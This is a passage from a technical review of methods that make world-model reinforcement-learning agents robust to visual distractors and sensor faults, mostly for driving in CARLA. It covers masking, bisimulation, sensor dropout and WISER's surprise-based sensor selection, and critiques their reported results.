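*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) introduces SAR, which trains the encoder so that a second network can predict a sequence of actions from the encoder's output. These actions come from the latest policy. This may solve part of the problem with inverse dynamics, because if the policy brakes for a car ahead, the encoder has to represent that car for the braking to be predictable.

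In Town04, SAR earned a reward of 193 over three training runs, compared with 149 for CURL, the best of the other methods. SAR drove 219 m on average, and CURL drove 173 m. SAR completed 30% of its episodes, while DrQ, the next best on this measure, completed 21%. However, SAR's crashes were more violent than DrQ's. Liang and colleagues think this may be because SAR drove further. They did not test a world-model agent, and their results can't be reliably compared with those of Iso-Dream++ because the cameras were different.

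Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, make two altered copies of every frame, one slightly shifted and one with heavier changes, such as to its colours. A network infers the action from one version of the current frame and the other version of the next frame, a task called inverse dynamics. A second network uses that action to predict the next encoded state. Features that depend on colour or lighting help little with either task, so training should push the encoder to drop them. In an ablation on the DeepMind Control Suite, adding inverse dynamics brought a large improvement.

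In CARLA, Kim and colleagues' method learned faster than its rivals and earned the highest return over three runs, although SODA, an earlier method based on altered images, came close. The paper was posted in 2025 but compares the method only with others from 2021 or earlier. Kim and colleagues also captured images of the same places under different weather and light and measured the distances between the encoded states. SODA's distances were 1.74 times as large as their method's on the highway and 2.43 times as large in town. Smaller distances are better only if the encoder still separates scenes that require different actions, such as a clear lane and a blocked one, and they did not report whether it does.

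## Masking distractors or giving up image reconstruction

Iso-Dream and TIA still reconstruct the clouds but store them separately from everything else. Other methods change the training target so that representing clouds does little or nothing to reduce the world model's loss. Some keep the reconstruction loss but concentrate it on the relevant pixels. Others remove the image decoder and train the latent state to predict something more compact than an image.

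### Reconstructing only known objects

If a person can say which objects matter, the loss can ignore the rest. Kim, Lanier and Fox (2025), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, built Segmentation Dreamer on this idea. It is a DreamerV3 agent that receives the complete camera image, and only the picture it must reconstruct is different. A mask $m_t$ equals 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the reconstruction loss becomes

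$$-\ln p_\phi(m_t \odot x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the earlier example with invented numbers, blurred clouds added 49 to the loss and a missing car added 12. With a mask that covers only the car, the clouds are black in every target. The model no longer needs to know anything about them, while the 12 points for the car remain.

The masks can come from the simulator or from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in an image. Kim and colleagues adapted such models with one to ten labelled examples. The resulting masks contain errors, and a missed leg is particularly harmful because the world model then learns from the target to leave that leg out.

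Their remedy is a second decoder that predicts the mask from the latent state. The image loss skips any pixel that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation model does not. The decoder can detect such omissions because the latent state draws on many frames, while the segmentation model processes each frame separately and its masks flicker.

Kim and colleagues tested the agent on six DeepMind Control tasks with driving videos as the background. With perfect masks, it scored about as well on most tasks as a DreamerV3 agent trained without distractors. The table shows average scores over four runs with masks from a segmentation model given one labelled example.

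| Task | Segmentation Dreamer | Without skipping doubtful pixels | Mask also applied to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 | 719 | 565 |
| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 521 | 408 | 457 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 | 486 | 524 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 | 790 | 689 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 | 415 | 642 |
| Walker Run | 730 | 557 | 589 |

Only about half of the advantages are statistically significant. Still, the last column suggests that masking the target is usually safer than masking the input. An error in an input mask hides part of the scene from the agent, but an error in a target mask doesn't.

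Even a mask that outlines objects perfectly can fall short if it leaves out one the agent needs. In Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues masked everything except the cheetah's body, and the agent scored lower than DreamerV3 did without distractors. When they also kept the ground, which the cheetah pushes against, the agent learned faster and closed much of the gap.

Kim and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of where masking is limited, since obstacles matter but nobody can specify them all in advance. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the mask doesn't include it, the reconstruction target is black at that spot, so drawing the mattress would raise the loss. The model could then learn that mattresses matter only through the reward and continue predictors, which would need collisions to learn from.

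### Lane following with a small robot

Kim and colleagues tested Segmentation Dreamer on a simple driving task, though not in CARLA. A small wheeled robot from the Duckietown platform had to follow the right-hand lane of a looping track. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in an Unreal Engine simulation that varied the background, lighting, lane colours and camera angle. The mask selected only the lane. One version of the agent reconstructed the lane's pixels, and another produced only a map of the lane's layout.

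Each agent then drove the real robot for five episodes per training run, with four runs in all. An episode could earn at most 300 points, and a robot that left the track lost 100.

| Agent | Average return on the real track |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained in a digital replica of the track | −172 |
| DreamerV3, trained with varied scenery | −120 |
| Larger DreamerV3, trained with varied scenery | 4 |
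| Segmentation Dreamer, lane pixels | 106 |
| Segmentation Dreamer, lane map | 116 |

The first agent had done well in the replica, but the real track's brightness and colours differed slightly. Training on varied scenery should prepare an agent for such differences. The ordinary DreamerV3 agents could not learn to drive from such scenery in 200,000 steps, but the mask let an agent learn from the same data.

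This experiment also gives some evidence on whether a larger model could represent both the road and the distractors. When training continued to 500,000 steps, the larger DreamerV3 drove about as well in simulation as the agent trained in the replica, while the smaller one still struggled. The extra capacity helped, but it took more training than masking to get the same result. Both networks were much smaller than a normal DreamerV3, so a full-sized agent might have coped better. The track also had no traffic, which made it easy to list what was relevant to driving.

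### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

Hutson and colleagues avoid the need for a list. Their method, policy-shaped prediction, gives a pixel more weight in the reconstruction loss if changing it would change the agent's action. It adds the components of the expected action into one number $a$ and computes the derivative of $a$ with respect to every pixel. These derivatives are noisy, so the method averages their sizes over each object:

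$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{j \in S(i)} \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Here $S(i)$ is the set of pixels in the same object as pixel $i$. A general segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model, finds the objects without knowing which of them matter. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1, giving $W'_i$, and mixes in a small uniform weight:

$$W''_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1$$

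The loss multiplies the reconstruction error at each pixel by $W''_i$. Suppose the average derivative is 10 on the car ahead, 0.1 on the clouds and 0.5 on the rest of the image. With the areas from the earlier example (1%, 40% and 59%), the final weights are about 20.8 for the car and 0.31 for the clouds. Leaving out the car now adds about 256 to the loss and blurring the clouds adds about 15, whereas originally blurring the clouds added more.

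The weakness is that the weights depend on the agent's current policy. If the policy doesn't yet respond to cars, the derivative on the car is close to zero and the car's weight falls to 0.1. Leaving out the car then adds only about 1.2 to the loss, so training does little to make the model represent it, and the policy cannot learn to respond to a car that is missing from the latent state. Hutson and colleagues say that training can get stuck this way, which is one reason for the uniform weight.

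Adding up the action's components could also hide relevant pixels. If changing a pixel raises the steering command by as much as it lowers the throttle, the two effects cancel. Averaging over the object's pixels reduces this problem unless the effects cancel in most of them.

The method also targets distractions that the agent's own actions cause. A small network is trained to infer the previous action from the encoder's output for the current frame, while the encoder is trained to make this network fail. The encoder doesn't need to supply the action because the memory $h_t$ already receives it directly. Inverse dynamics in Iso-Dream rewards states that reveal the action, which seems to conflict with this approach, but it compares two successive states. Hutson and colleagues' network receives only a single frame, which can show where the car is in its lane without revealing the last steering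 command.

Hutson and colleagues report that the method doubled robustness against challenging distractors, including their action-dependent background, and performed similarly without them. The results varied more between runs than the team wanted, particularly on Hopper Stand. The weights usually highlighted the simulated body, and sometimes only the cheetah's rear leg when that was the only leg near the ground. All the tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, with plain or altered backgrounds, rather than a driving simulator.

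### Filtering the image before the encoder

In TaskSense, Islam and Huber filter the input as well as the target. They divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid, and a small network assigns each cell an attention value between 0 and 1. It computes these values from the previous latent state:

$$\theta_t = \sigma\big(f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each output into that range. During training, the agent samples a random mask around these values. While acting, it uses the values themselves. It multiplies the image by the mask and passes the result to the encoder, along with the mask itself, so that the encoder can distinguish a dark object from a dimmed one. The decoder then has to reconstruct only the filtered image.

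The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

The first term contains DreamerV3's usual losses on the latent dynamics, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures the reconstruction of the filtered image. The sparsity term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the average attention value, which is lower for smaller masks. A completely black mask would minimise that term, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ requires that the agent's action be predictable from the encoded frames, as in inverse dynamics. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$, attention became diffuse and the scores fell substantially. The scores also fell when a fixed mask replaced the random one in training.

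With natural images in the background, TaskSense averaged a score of 490 over six DeepMind Control tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. The largest gain was on Walker Run, from 286 to 531. Both agents still failed on Cartpole Swingup, scoring 140 and 125.

Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on ordinary backgrounds, but their scores support this for only three of the six tasks. TaskSense averaged 708 to DreamerV3's 777, and on Walker Run it scored 474 to DreamerV3's 724. Filtering therefore removed something useful on some tasks, although the experiments don't show what.

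The TaskSense paper does not test its agent in a driving simulator, where deciding where to look before processing the new frame could be dangerous. If a pedestrian steps out in a cell with an attention value of 0.05, the encoder receives the pedestrian at 5% of the original brightness, and the next mask can respond only to that dimmed image. Random masks sometimes reveal neglected cells during training, but the agent doesn't use random masks while acting.

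Inverse dynamics may also select the wrong cells, because the features that reveal an action can omit the car ahead. Islam and Huber acknowledge the general problem, which appeared on Cheetah Run when attention focused on the legs and suppressed the torso.

### Predicting a category instead of a picture

DreamerPro removes the decoder, so no term in its loss counts pixels. It learns a set of prototypes, vectors that each stand for a group of similar frames. For every frame, the encoder produces a vector, and its similarity to each prototype determines how strongly the frame belongs to each group. The latent state has to predict these memberships:

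$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = -\sum_k w_k \ln v_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the frame's membership of group $k$, and $v_k$ is the membership predicted from the latent state. The targets $w_k$ spread each batch of frames evenly over the prototypes, which stops the model from putting every frame in the same group.

A frame's group contains much less information than its pixels, so the model no longer has to store the outline of every cloud. But the loss doesn't specify what the groups should be based on, so the model could sort frames by cloud cover as easily as by the distance to the car ahead. This may explain why DreamerPro did so badly with Hutson and colleagues' predictable backgrounds. On ordinary videos, Kim and colleagues found it the strongest of the four earlier methods they compared with Segmentation Dreamer, though it often needed more training than Segmentation Dreamer and reached lower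 scores.

DreamerPro's designers did not build it for driving. Pan and colleagues later ran it in CARLA, where it scored lower than Iso-Dream++.

### Grouping states by their rewards

Bisimulation gives the model a reason to group frames by what matters to the task. Two states count as alike if they yield like rewards and lead to like states. The distance between states $s_i$ and $s_j$ is

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, \mathrm{E}\big[d(s_{i+1}, s_{j+1})\big]$$

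where $s$ is the whole latent state, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards under the current policy, and $s_{i+1}$ and $s_{j+1}$ are the states that follow. An empty road in sunshine and the same road under clouds give equal rewards now and later, so their distance is zero. Suppose a stationary car blocks one of two otherwise identical roads. The rewards are the same for two steps and then differ by 10, because the agent must brake or crash. With $\gamma = 0.997$, that alone makes the distance about 9.9.

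*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) combines this principle with masking in a hybrid recurrent state-space model (HRSSM) with two branches. The first branch receives video with random space-time blocks masked out. The second receives the complete video, and its weights are a slowly updated average of the first branch's weights. Both use the first branch's memory.

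The model learns to match the latent state from the masked video to the one from the complete video, instead of reconstructing an image. The loss for this latent reconstruction is the squared difference between the two normalised states. Another loss makes the distance between pairs of latent states agree with the bisimulation formula. The model also keeps DreamerV3's losses for predicting the next code, the reward and the end of the episode.

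Sun and colleagues argue that neither masking nor bisimulation is enough alone. Masking random blocks of the video can hide things the agent needs, so matching masked and complete videos does not ensure that the state represents the task. Bisimulation relies on the model's own predictions of the next state, which unpredictable scenery can corrupt.

Sun and colleagues tested HRSSM on DeepMind Control tasks with video backgrounds and on two robot-arm tasks set against realistic images of homes. On the tap-turning task, HRSSM averaged 278 over six runs, compared with 138 for DreamerV3. On the cube-lifting task, it scored 284, compared with 274 for TIA. On Cartpole Swingup with distractions, HRSSM did slightly worse than two older methods. Sun and colleagues suspect that the random blocks hid the thin pole, and suggest that learned masks might work better.

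Their experiments did not include driving, but Zollicoffer and colleagues later tested HRSSM under sensor noise in CARLA.

### When rewards are rare

Bisimulation depends on differences in reward. If an agent earns a reward only at its destination and has never arrived, every reward in its data is zero. The reward term in the formula is then zero for every pair of states. Setting the distance between every pair to zero satisfies the rest of the formula, so a clear road and a blocked one count as equivalent.

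A bound from Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), which Sun and colleagues cite, leads to the same conclusion. Under certain conditions on the learned model, no two states can be further apart than

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If all rewards are equal, this maximum distance is zero.

HRSSM's other losses provide little protection against collapse in that extreme case. If the model assigned the same state to every frame, the states for the masked and complete videos would match perfectly, and both the next state and the constant reward would be easy to predict. The end-of-episode signal would still distinguish crashes, and the slowly updated branch may make a complete collapse less likely in practice. Sun and colleagues did not report a test with sparse rewards in their main experiments.

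Many CARLA tasks reduce this risk by rewarding speed at every step. But as with TIA, the model may still leave out hazards that rarely affect the reward in training, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

Masks of known objects don't have this weakness, because they mark what matters in the image before the agent earns any reward. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Segmentation Dreamer was the only agent to learn the sparse-reward Cartpole task with distractors. The comparison included DreamerPro and TIA but not HRSSM.

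### Planning towards a goal image

Two models from October 2026 also avoid pixel reconstruction, but they are not reinforcement-learning agents. They learn from recorded frames and actions without rewards. They act by planning a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome resembles a goal image. Their designers have not tested either model on driving.

*CF-JEPA* divides a latent state of 192 numbers into 128 for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. The model uses the action to predict the next state of the controlled part only. One network has to recover the action from this part, while an adversarial loss removes information about the action from the other part. Another loss spreads the states out, which makes the encoder less likely to map every image to the same point. The planner compares only the 128 controlled numbers with the goal.

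The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image. The table compares CF-JEPA's success rates with those of LeWM, the model it builds on, and SMWM, which uses inverse dynamics but does not divide the state. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task and number of rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, none | 86% | 66% | 61% |
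| Reacher, 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| PushT, none | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| PushT, 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| PushT, 64 | not tested | 27% | 57% |

The models had trained with the rectangles, so the test did not measure how well they handle unfamiliar distractors. Dividing the state helped most when there were many rectangles or the relevant object was small, like Reacher's thin arm. But without distractors, LeWM did better than the divided-state model on both tasks.

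A third task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, shows how a benchmark can overstate robustness. CF-JEPA's success rate on this task stayed the same even when the entire scene was hidden. The robot's controller could reach the goal without the current image, so the planner needed only a usable representation of the goal.

The rectangles never covered the objects involved in the task, so the tests did not include distractors that hide the task itself, which *CF-JEPA* cannot handle.

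ConfigWM, the model in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, uses a written query, such as "red ball", to specify what matters. Its encoder trains on pairs of images of the same moment, one with up to eight moving objects that resemble the target and one without them. The encoder learns to predict the representation of the clean image from the cluttered image and the query. A separate model then learns how actions change that representation.

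With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its distractor-free success rate, averaged over three tasks, while the other models kept 42.0%. Those models had trained with the same number of distractors as in the test, so exposure alone did not teach them which object to follow. But ConfigWM also had far more guidance, from about 57 million pairs of source and clean images.

When queries named a different object in the scene, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved by random actions. Such a query is equivalent to a mask that misses the relevant object. In traffic, the relevant object can change within a second from the car ahead to a cyclist at a junction, so a fixed query would soon be wrong. A query for "anything I might hit" would bring back the problem of unlisted obstacles.

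### When the relevant pixels are missing

A model that ignores scenery perfectly can still fail in glare, because a completely white image looks the same whether the road ahead is empty or blocked. The agent then has to get the missing information from its memory or from another sensor.

The masks and weights in Segmentation Dreamer and policy-shaped prediction affect only training. While acting, both methods run the same steps as DreamerV3, so a white frame can corrupt the code and the memory in the same way.

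TaskSense might help if the glare stays in cells that the mask already dims, such as the sky. When the glare covers the road, the mask either lets it through or dims the road too. The mask also depends on the previous latent state, so if glare corrupts that state, the next mask may hide the car ahead even after the camera has recovered.

HRSSM is better prepared for blocked views because it learns to infer the complete state from videos with missing blocks. Small missing blocks leave clues in the surrounding pixels and neighbouring frames. A long whiteout removes these clues, and the glare also looks different from the masks used in training.

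Kim and colleagues tested a milder form of occlusion. A moving blue rectangle appeared near the centre of the image for four to six frames at a time, affecting about a quarter of all frames. Segmentation Dreamer scored 740 on Walker Run, almost the same as DreamerV3's 752 without any disturbance. It scored 688 when the loss did not skip doubtful pixels. When the rectangle covered a leg, the segmentation model left the leg out of the target, but the second decoder could still infer the leg's position, so the loss did not train the world model to forget it.

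This shows that a world model can handle brief occlusions if it has trained on them. The agent had trained with the same kind of rectangle, part of the body often remained visible, and about 20 clear frames followed each occlusion. Mud on a lens may leave no clear frames.

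## Training for missing sensors and switching off suspect ones

The approach that prepared Segmentation Dreamer for occlusion can also work for sensor noise. If the training data contain corrupted frames, the world model can learn which information in them is still usable. But a real fault may look nothing like the faults in training.

### Training on grainy frames

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Zollicoffer and colleagues call their agent trained this way Augmented and the unprotected one Base. In the CARLA tests with several inputs, Augmented was more stable than Base under moderate Gaussian noise, but its scores still fell noticeably as more sensors failed.

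An encoder that handles grain may still fail under glare or latency. Averaging many pixels cancels most of the grain, but glare shifts them all in the same direction. If glare raises a patch of road from a brightness of 0.3 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average is off by 0.7 however many pixels the encoder combines. Averaging doesn't correct latency either, because a late frame is out of date rather than grainy.

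One of Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests suggests that such training can transfer badly to faults it did not include. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to detect corrupted frames so that an agent with a single input could reject them. Its 200,000 training frames were either clean or contained Gaussian noise. On the Four Lane task, with 75% of frames corrupted, the agent averaged 572 under Gaussian noise and 484 under occlusion, but −188 under chromatic aberration, −466 under jitter and −578 under glare. The scores varied widely (±634 for glare), but the gap between Gaussian noise and glare is about 1,150 points. The evidence is indirect because only the classifier, not the driving policy, was trained on noise.

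Designers could instead train on every fault they can think of. Training on a fault helps agents handle it later, as it did for the maze robots that had practised with blackout zones. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that nobody can anticipate every fault and that training on altered data can require many more samples. However, they did not test an agent trained on all six of their noise types, so their results don't show how well this approach would work.

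### Blanking sensors at random

Sensor dropout blanks randomly chosen sensors during training, so that the agent learns to act on the remaining ones. If the agent can later identify a faulty sensor, it can blank that sensor and continue in a situation it has practised. Training does not require a list of faults, because the response is the same whatever caused the fault.

*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to navigation policies. A policy that combined several sensors but was trained without dropout performed poorly when some of them failed. Dropout made learning much faster but slightly lowered final performance.

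*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Random Masked Encoder, which also trains policies with masked inputs. Earlier methods tried to recover missing readings from past ones, or retrained the policy once the robot was in use. Skand and colleagues report that their policies handled failures in cameras and in the sensors that measure a robot's own body, and that the method did not significantly increase training time. They studied robot control in general, not driving.

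WISER's version, Algorithm 1 in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, works as follows at every time step of every training sequence:

1. Count the available inputs, $n$.
2. Draw a whole number $u$ between 0 and $n-1$, all equally likely.
3. Put the inputs in random order.
4. Blank the first $u$ of them.

At least one input always remains. With seven inputs, the agent receives all of them in a seventh of the time steps and a single input in another seventh. Each input is blank 3/7 of the time. If training instead blanked each input independently at that rate, the agent would receive all seven in only 2% of steps and exactly one in 2.5%. Drawing the number of inputs first trains the agent much more often on severe losses.

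This masking gives the agent little practice with long outages, though, because the algorithm draws a new mask at every step. The chance that a particular camera stays blank for ten steps in a row, or one second at ten frames per second, is $(3/7)^{10}$, about 1 in 4,800. During training, the memory $h_t$ will therefore usually contain information from a recent frame of every sensor, whereas mud could block a camera for the rest of a drive.

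The printed algorithm also doesn't specify whether the decoder has to reconstruct the original images or the ones with blanks. With the original images as the target, the model must learn to infer the missing view from the others, whereas with the blanked images it can learn to output a black image without inferring anything about the missing view.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared learning curves with and without dropout on their three CARLA tasks and three Safety Gymnasium tasks. The agents with dropout learned more slowly at first, then reached similar or slightly higher final scores with less variation. Liu and colleagues had instead found faster learning and a slightly lower final score with dropout, so the effect probably depends on the agent and the task.

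The curves suggest that dropout does little harm, but they do not measure how much it helps DreamerV3 under noise when the agent cannot choose between sensors. Other researchers could measure this, because GeighZ's *WISER* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains two checkpoints for the right-turn task, one labelled "dropout".

### Choosing sensors by surprise

An agent trained with dropout can drive without a faulty camera, but it must still detect which camera is faulty. The Random Masked Encoder has no way to do this. Engineers often use redundant sensors, which measure the same thing and can be checked against each other. WISER instead compares each sensor with the world model's prediction.

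In principle, the agent should try every group of sensors $G$ and keep the one whose encoded observation $x_t^G$ causes the least surprise:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t^{G}) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Seven sensors form 127 non-empty groups, and the model would have to process each group at every time step. Algorithm 2 tries only some of them:

1. Keep one sensor, blank the others, and compute the posterior, a code sampled from it, and the surprise. Do this for each sensor in turn.
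2. Sort the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Start again from the full set. Blank the most surprising sensor and compute the surprise of the rest, then blank the second most surprising as well, and so on.
4. Of all the codes computed so far, pass the one with the least surprise to the actor.

Suppose a car has a front camera, a LiDAR and a map, and glare turns the camera image white. The camera alone might have a surprise of 11, the LiDAR 2.5 and the map 3. The algorithm blanks the camera first, and the LiDAR and map together might then have a surprise of 1.8. That is the lowest value, so the actor receives the code based on the LiDAR and map.

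Dropout is necessary here because missing inputs would otherwise cause surprise themselves, and the scores in the first step might then reflect the six blank inputs more than the sensor being tested.

For seven sensors, the algorithm needs at most 14 passes through the model, seven in the first step and seven in the third. Zollicoffer and colleagues give its complexity as $O(n \log n)$, where the logarithm comes from sorting. The number of model passes grows linearly with the number of sensors, so twenty sensors would need at most 40, compared with 1,048,575 for an exhaustive search. Sorting the sensors determines all the groups in the third step, so a computer could process them in parallel.

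### Gaps in the printed algorithm

As printed, Algorithm 2 never scores the complete set of sensors, because the third step blanks one before it computes anything. An agent that followed it literally would drive with at least one sensor switched off even when all seven worked. According to the main text, the agent avoids the full observation only if some sensors cause abnormally high surprise. That condition would solve the problem, but the printed steps don't include it.

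If the third step continues to the end, it blanks every sensor and scores the result. Algorithm 1 always leaves one input intact, so the agent has never trained on a completely blank observation, and its response to one is hard to predict. If the blank input left the posterior equal to the prior, the surprise would be zero. The blank input would then be chosen in every comparison, and the agent would drive on its predictions alone.

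The pass before that is redundant because it keeps only the least surprising sensor, which the first step has already scored. The 14 passes therefore cover 12 different non-empty groups. An optional depth limit can prevent both problems by stopping the third step early. The released code may handle these cases differently.

### Four agents in CARLA

The main comparison in CARLA includes Base, Augmented, an agent with the Random Masked Encoder, and WISER, which combines dropout with the choice of sensors. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the plotted results as follows:

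| Agent | Trained with | Chooses sensors | Result as more sensors fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Clean data | No | Steepest decline on every task |
| Augmented | Gaussian noise | No | Steadier under moderate Gaussian noise, but a noticeable decline |
| Random Masked Encoder | Blanked sensors | No | Less variable, but sensitive to glare and latency |
| WISER | Blanked sensors | Yes | Highest curve, with a mild decline |

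WISER's advantage was clearest under glare and jitter. Under latency, its scores fell but stayed positive, while the Random Masked Encoder and Base both failed abruptly.

Under Gaussian noise, WISER performed about as well as Augmented on the Stop Sign task, though only Augmented had trained on that noise. This is a good result for a method that needs no examples of the fault. It also shows that choosing sensors brings no clear gain when the designers have correctly predicted the noise and trained for it. An agent could use both methods, but the comparison doesn't include one that does.

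WISER and the Random Masked Encoder both train with blanked inputs, so the difference between their scores is the best available estimate of what choosing sensors contributes. Other details of their training may also differ, however. It would be useful to add an agent that trains with dropout and is told which sensors have failed. If it scored much higher than WISER, that would mean surprise often selects the wrong sensors.

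Zollicoffer and colleagues compared Algorithm 2 with an exhaustive search, and the two usually earned similar scores across the three tasks and four noise types. Both did well under glare, where they consistently found and suppressed the white images. They conclude that surprise ranks sensors reliably by their usefulness. But the exhaustive search also picks the group with the least surprise, so it would share any mistake caused by that criterion. The comparison shows that Algorithm 2 finds groups about as good as the full search does, and suggests that leaving out the complete set of sensors lowers scores little.

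A high score with most sensors switched off can also mean that the task hardly required them. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* measured how much performance various robot agents lose when they receive no observations for a while. In many commonly studied tasks, the missing information was rarely critical. Its value depended largely on the task, especially on how random the dynamics were. Fully trained agents also withstood the loss better than agents early in their training.

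In CARLA, a car that has started a right turn on a quiet road may need little new sensor data to finish it, but new data is essential when a pedestrian might step out at any moment. Running each task with every sensor blanked would show how much of WISER's score depends on the sensors it keeps.

### Three views in Safety Gymnasium

In Safety Gymnasium, WISER was the most robust agent overall when one of the robot's three views failed. It handled glare and occlusion particularly well because the other two views still showed the scene.

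The evidence on safety is weaker. The main text describes WISER's ratio of score to cost as "competitive", while the appendix reports consistent improvements on all three tasks. An agent can have a high ratio and still exceed the cost limit, so neither description shows whether the WISER agent stayed within it.

Algorithm 2 also saves only one pass here at full depth. It needs six passes, while an exhaustive search would take seven, one for each non-empty group of the three views, and would include the complete set.

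### When the surprising sensor is right

Algorithm 2 treats a surprising reading as a sign of a fault, but a working sensor can also give a surprising reading when something changes on the road. Suppose the agent is driving 20 m behind another car and predicts that the gap will stay the same. One camera works and the other has frozen on an old image. The car ahead then brakes hard. The table uses the earlier one-number filter with the same settings as in the frozen-camera example.

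| Frame | True gap | Predicted gap | Surprise, working camera | Surprise, frozen camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 m | 20 m | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 14 m | 20 m | 15.3 | 0.75 |

In the first frame, the frozen camera's reading matches the prediction, so the algorithm keeps that camera and switches off the working one. The agent then predicts 20 m again. By the second frame the true gap has shrunk further, so the working camera's reading is even further from the prediction and the algorithm keeps it switched off. The agent may not correct the error before the crash.

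This can happen even when every sensor works. If a cyclist swerves into the lane, only some of the agent's inputs show it. One of the seven CARLA inputs is a bird's-eye view that contains only waypoints, the points along the planned route. This view looks the same with or without the cyclist, so it could cause the least surprise. An agent that relied on it could follow the route but would not detect the need to brake.

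The criterion also tends to favour sensors that provide little information. In the filter, the average surprise that a working sensor causes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{P}{R}\Big)$$

where $P$ and $R$ are again the error variances of the prediction and the sensor. If the prediction is typically off by 1 m, a sensor that is accurate to about 0.31 m causes an average surprise of 1.2 nats, and one with a typical error of 3 m causes only 0.05. Both work as designed, but the algorithm would usually choose the vague one. CARLA's collision detector is an extreme case, since it reports nothing until the car hits something.

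WISER's good scores suggest that these mistakes were not common on the three driving tasks. Blanking most of the inputs also produces surprise, which may help by discouraging the agent from relying on a single uninformative sensor. Counting how often the agent used each sensor would show whether it avoids these mistakes. Zollicoffer and colleagues also mention that the search can be restricted to groups that include certain sensors. A designer could require the front camera, for example, but the agent would then have to keep using it even if it failed.

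Another safeguard would be to check whether sensors with surprising readings agree with each other. A real cyclist should appear at the same place in the front camera and the LiDAR, while two independent faults are unlikely to produce the same false object. Algorithm 2 compares each group only with the prediction, not with the other groups.

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran two tests with real changes in the scene. The first used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and gave the agent six representations of the same scene. In one version some cows attacked like zombies, in another a new enemy looked harmless on the map of dangers, and in a third all the grass turned bright yellow. Choosing representations by how surprising they were improved the scores. Using only the least surprising one tended to work better than the full algorithm for the new enemies, which affected many representations.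 The full algorithm worked better for the yellow grass.

So discarding surprising data does not always hurt, even when the change is real. But a Crafter agent can survive a few attacks, whereas a driver who fails to notice a cyclist the first time may hit them. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider these experiments outside their main scope.

The second was the CARLA test with an accident or a blocked road, in which the agent was told to carry out a cautious manoeuvre and failed in 63% of cases. When WISER's frame-rejection method protected the agent's latent state, the failure rate fell to 7.7% and the average score rose from 266 to 390. Ignoring the unfamiliar images helped the agent finish a manoeuvre it had been told to make, but the test doesn't show that an agent which discards surprising data would begin one at the right time without being told.

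In WISER's tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always stays clean, so a good choice always exists. If every sensor failed, the algorithm would still have to return a code, and the least surprising group might only be the one whose errors happened to match the prediction. A harder test would have related sensors fail together and stay faulty for several seconds.

### Weighting sensors instead of switching them off

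Switching off a camera also discards the parts of its image that are still good. If mud covers the lower left corner, the camera may still be the only sensor that shows a traffic light. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of the damaged area and keeps the rest of the image.

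VG-SAF drives in CARLA with a front camera and a LiDAR. It learns from recordings of an autopilot that has access to the simulator's internal data, and predicts the next four points on the car's path. It is not a world-model agent and does not use reinforcement learning.

During training, software damages the inputs with eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of LiDAR fault. It also records the damage at each pixel as a number $M$ between 0 and 1, so nobody has to label the faults by hand. The perception networks learn to output a variance $V$ for every pixel, which should rise with the damage:

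$$\ln V_{\text{target}} = \ln V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

For most outputs $\alpha$ is 3, so the target for a destroyed pixel is $e^3$, or about 20 times, the clean value. A weight then reduces the influence of each cell of the image:

$$A = e^{-\eta \bar V}$$

$\bar V$ is the highest variance in the cell after the system puts the outputs on a common scale, and $\eta$ is a learned positive number. For example, if $\eta$ were 0.1, a clean cell with a variance of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, while a noisy cell with a variance of 20 would keep 14%.

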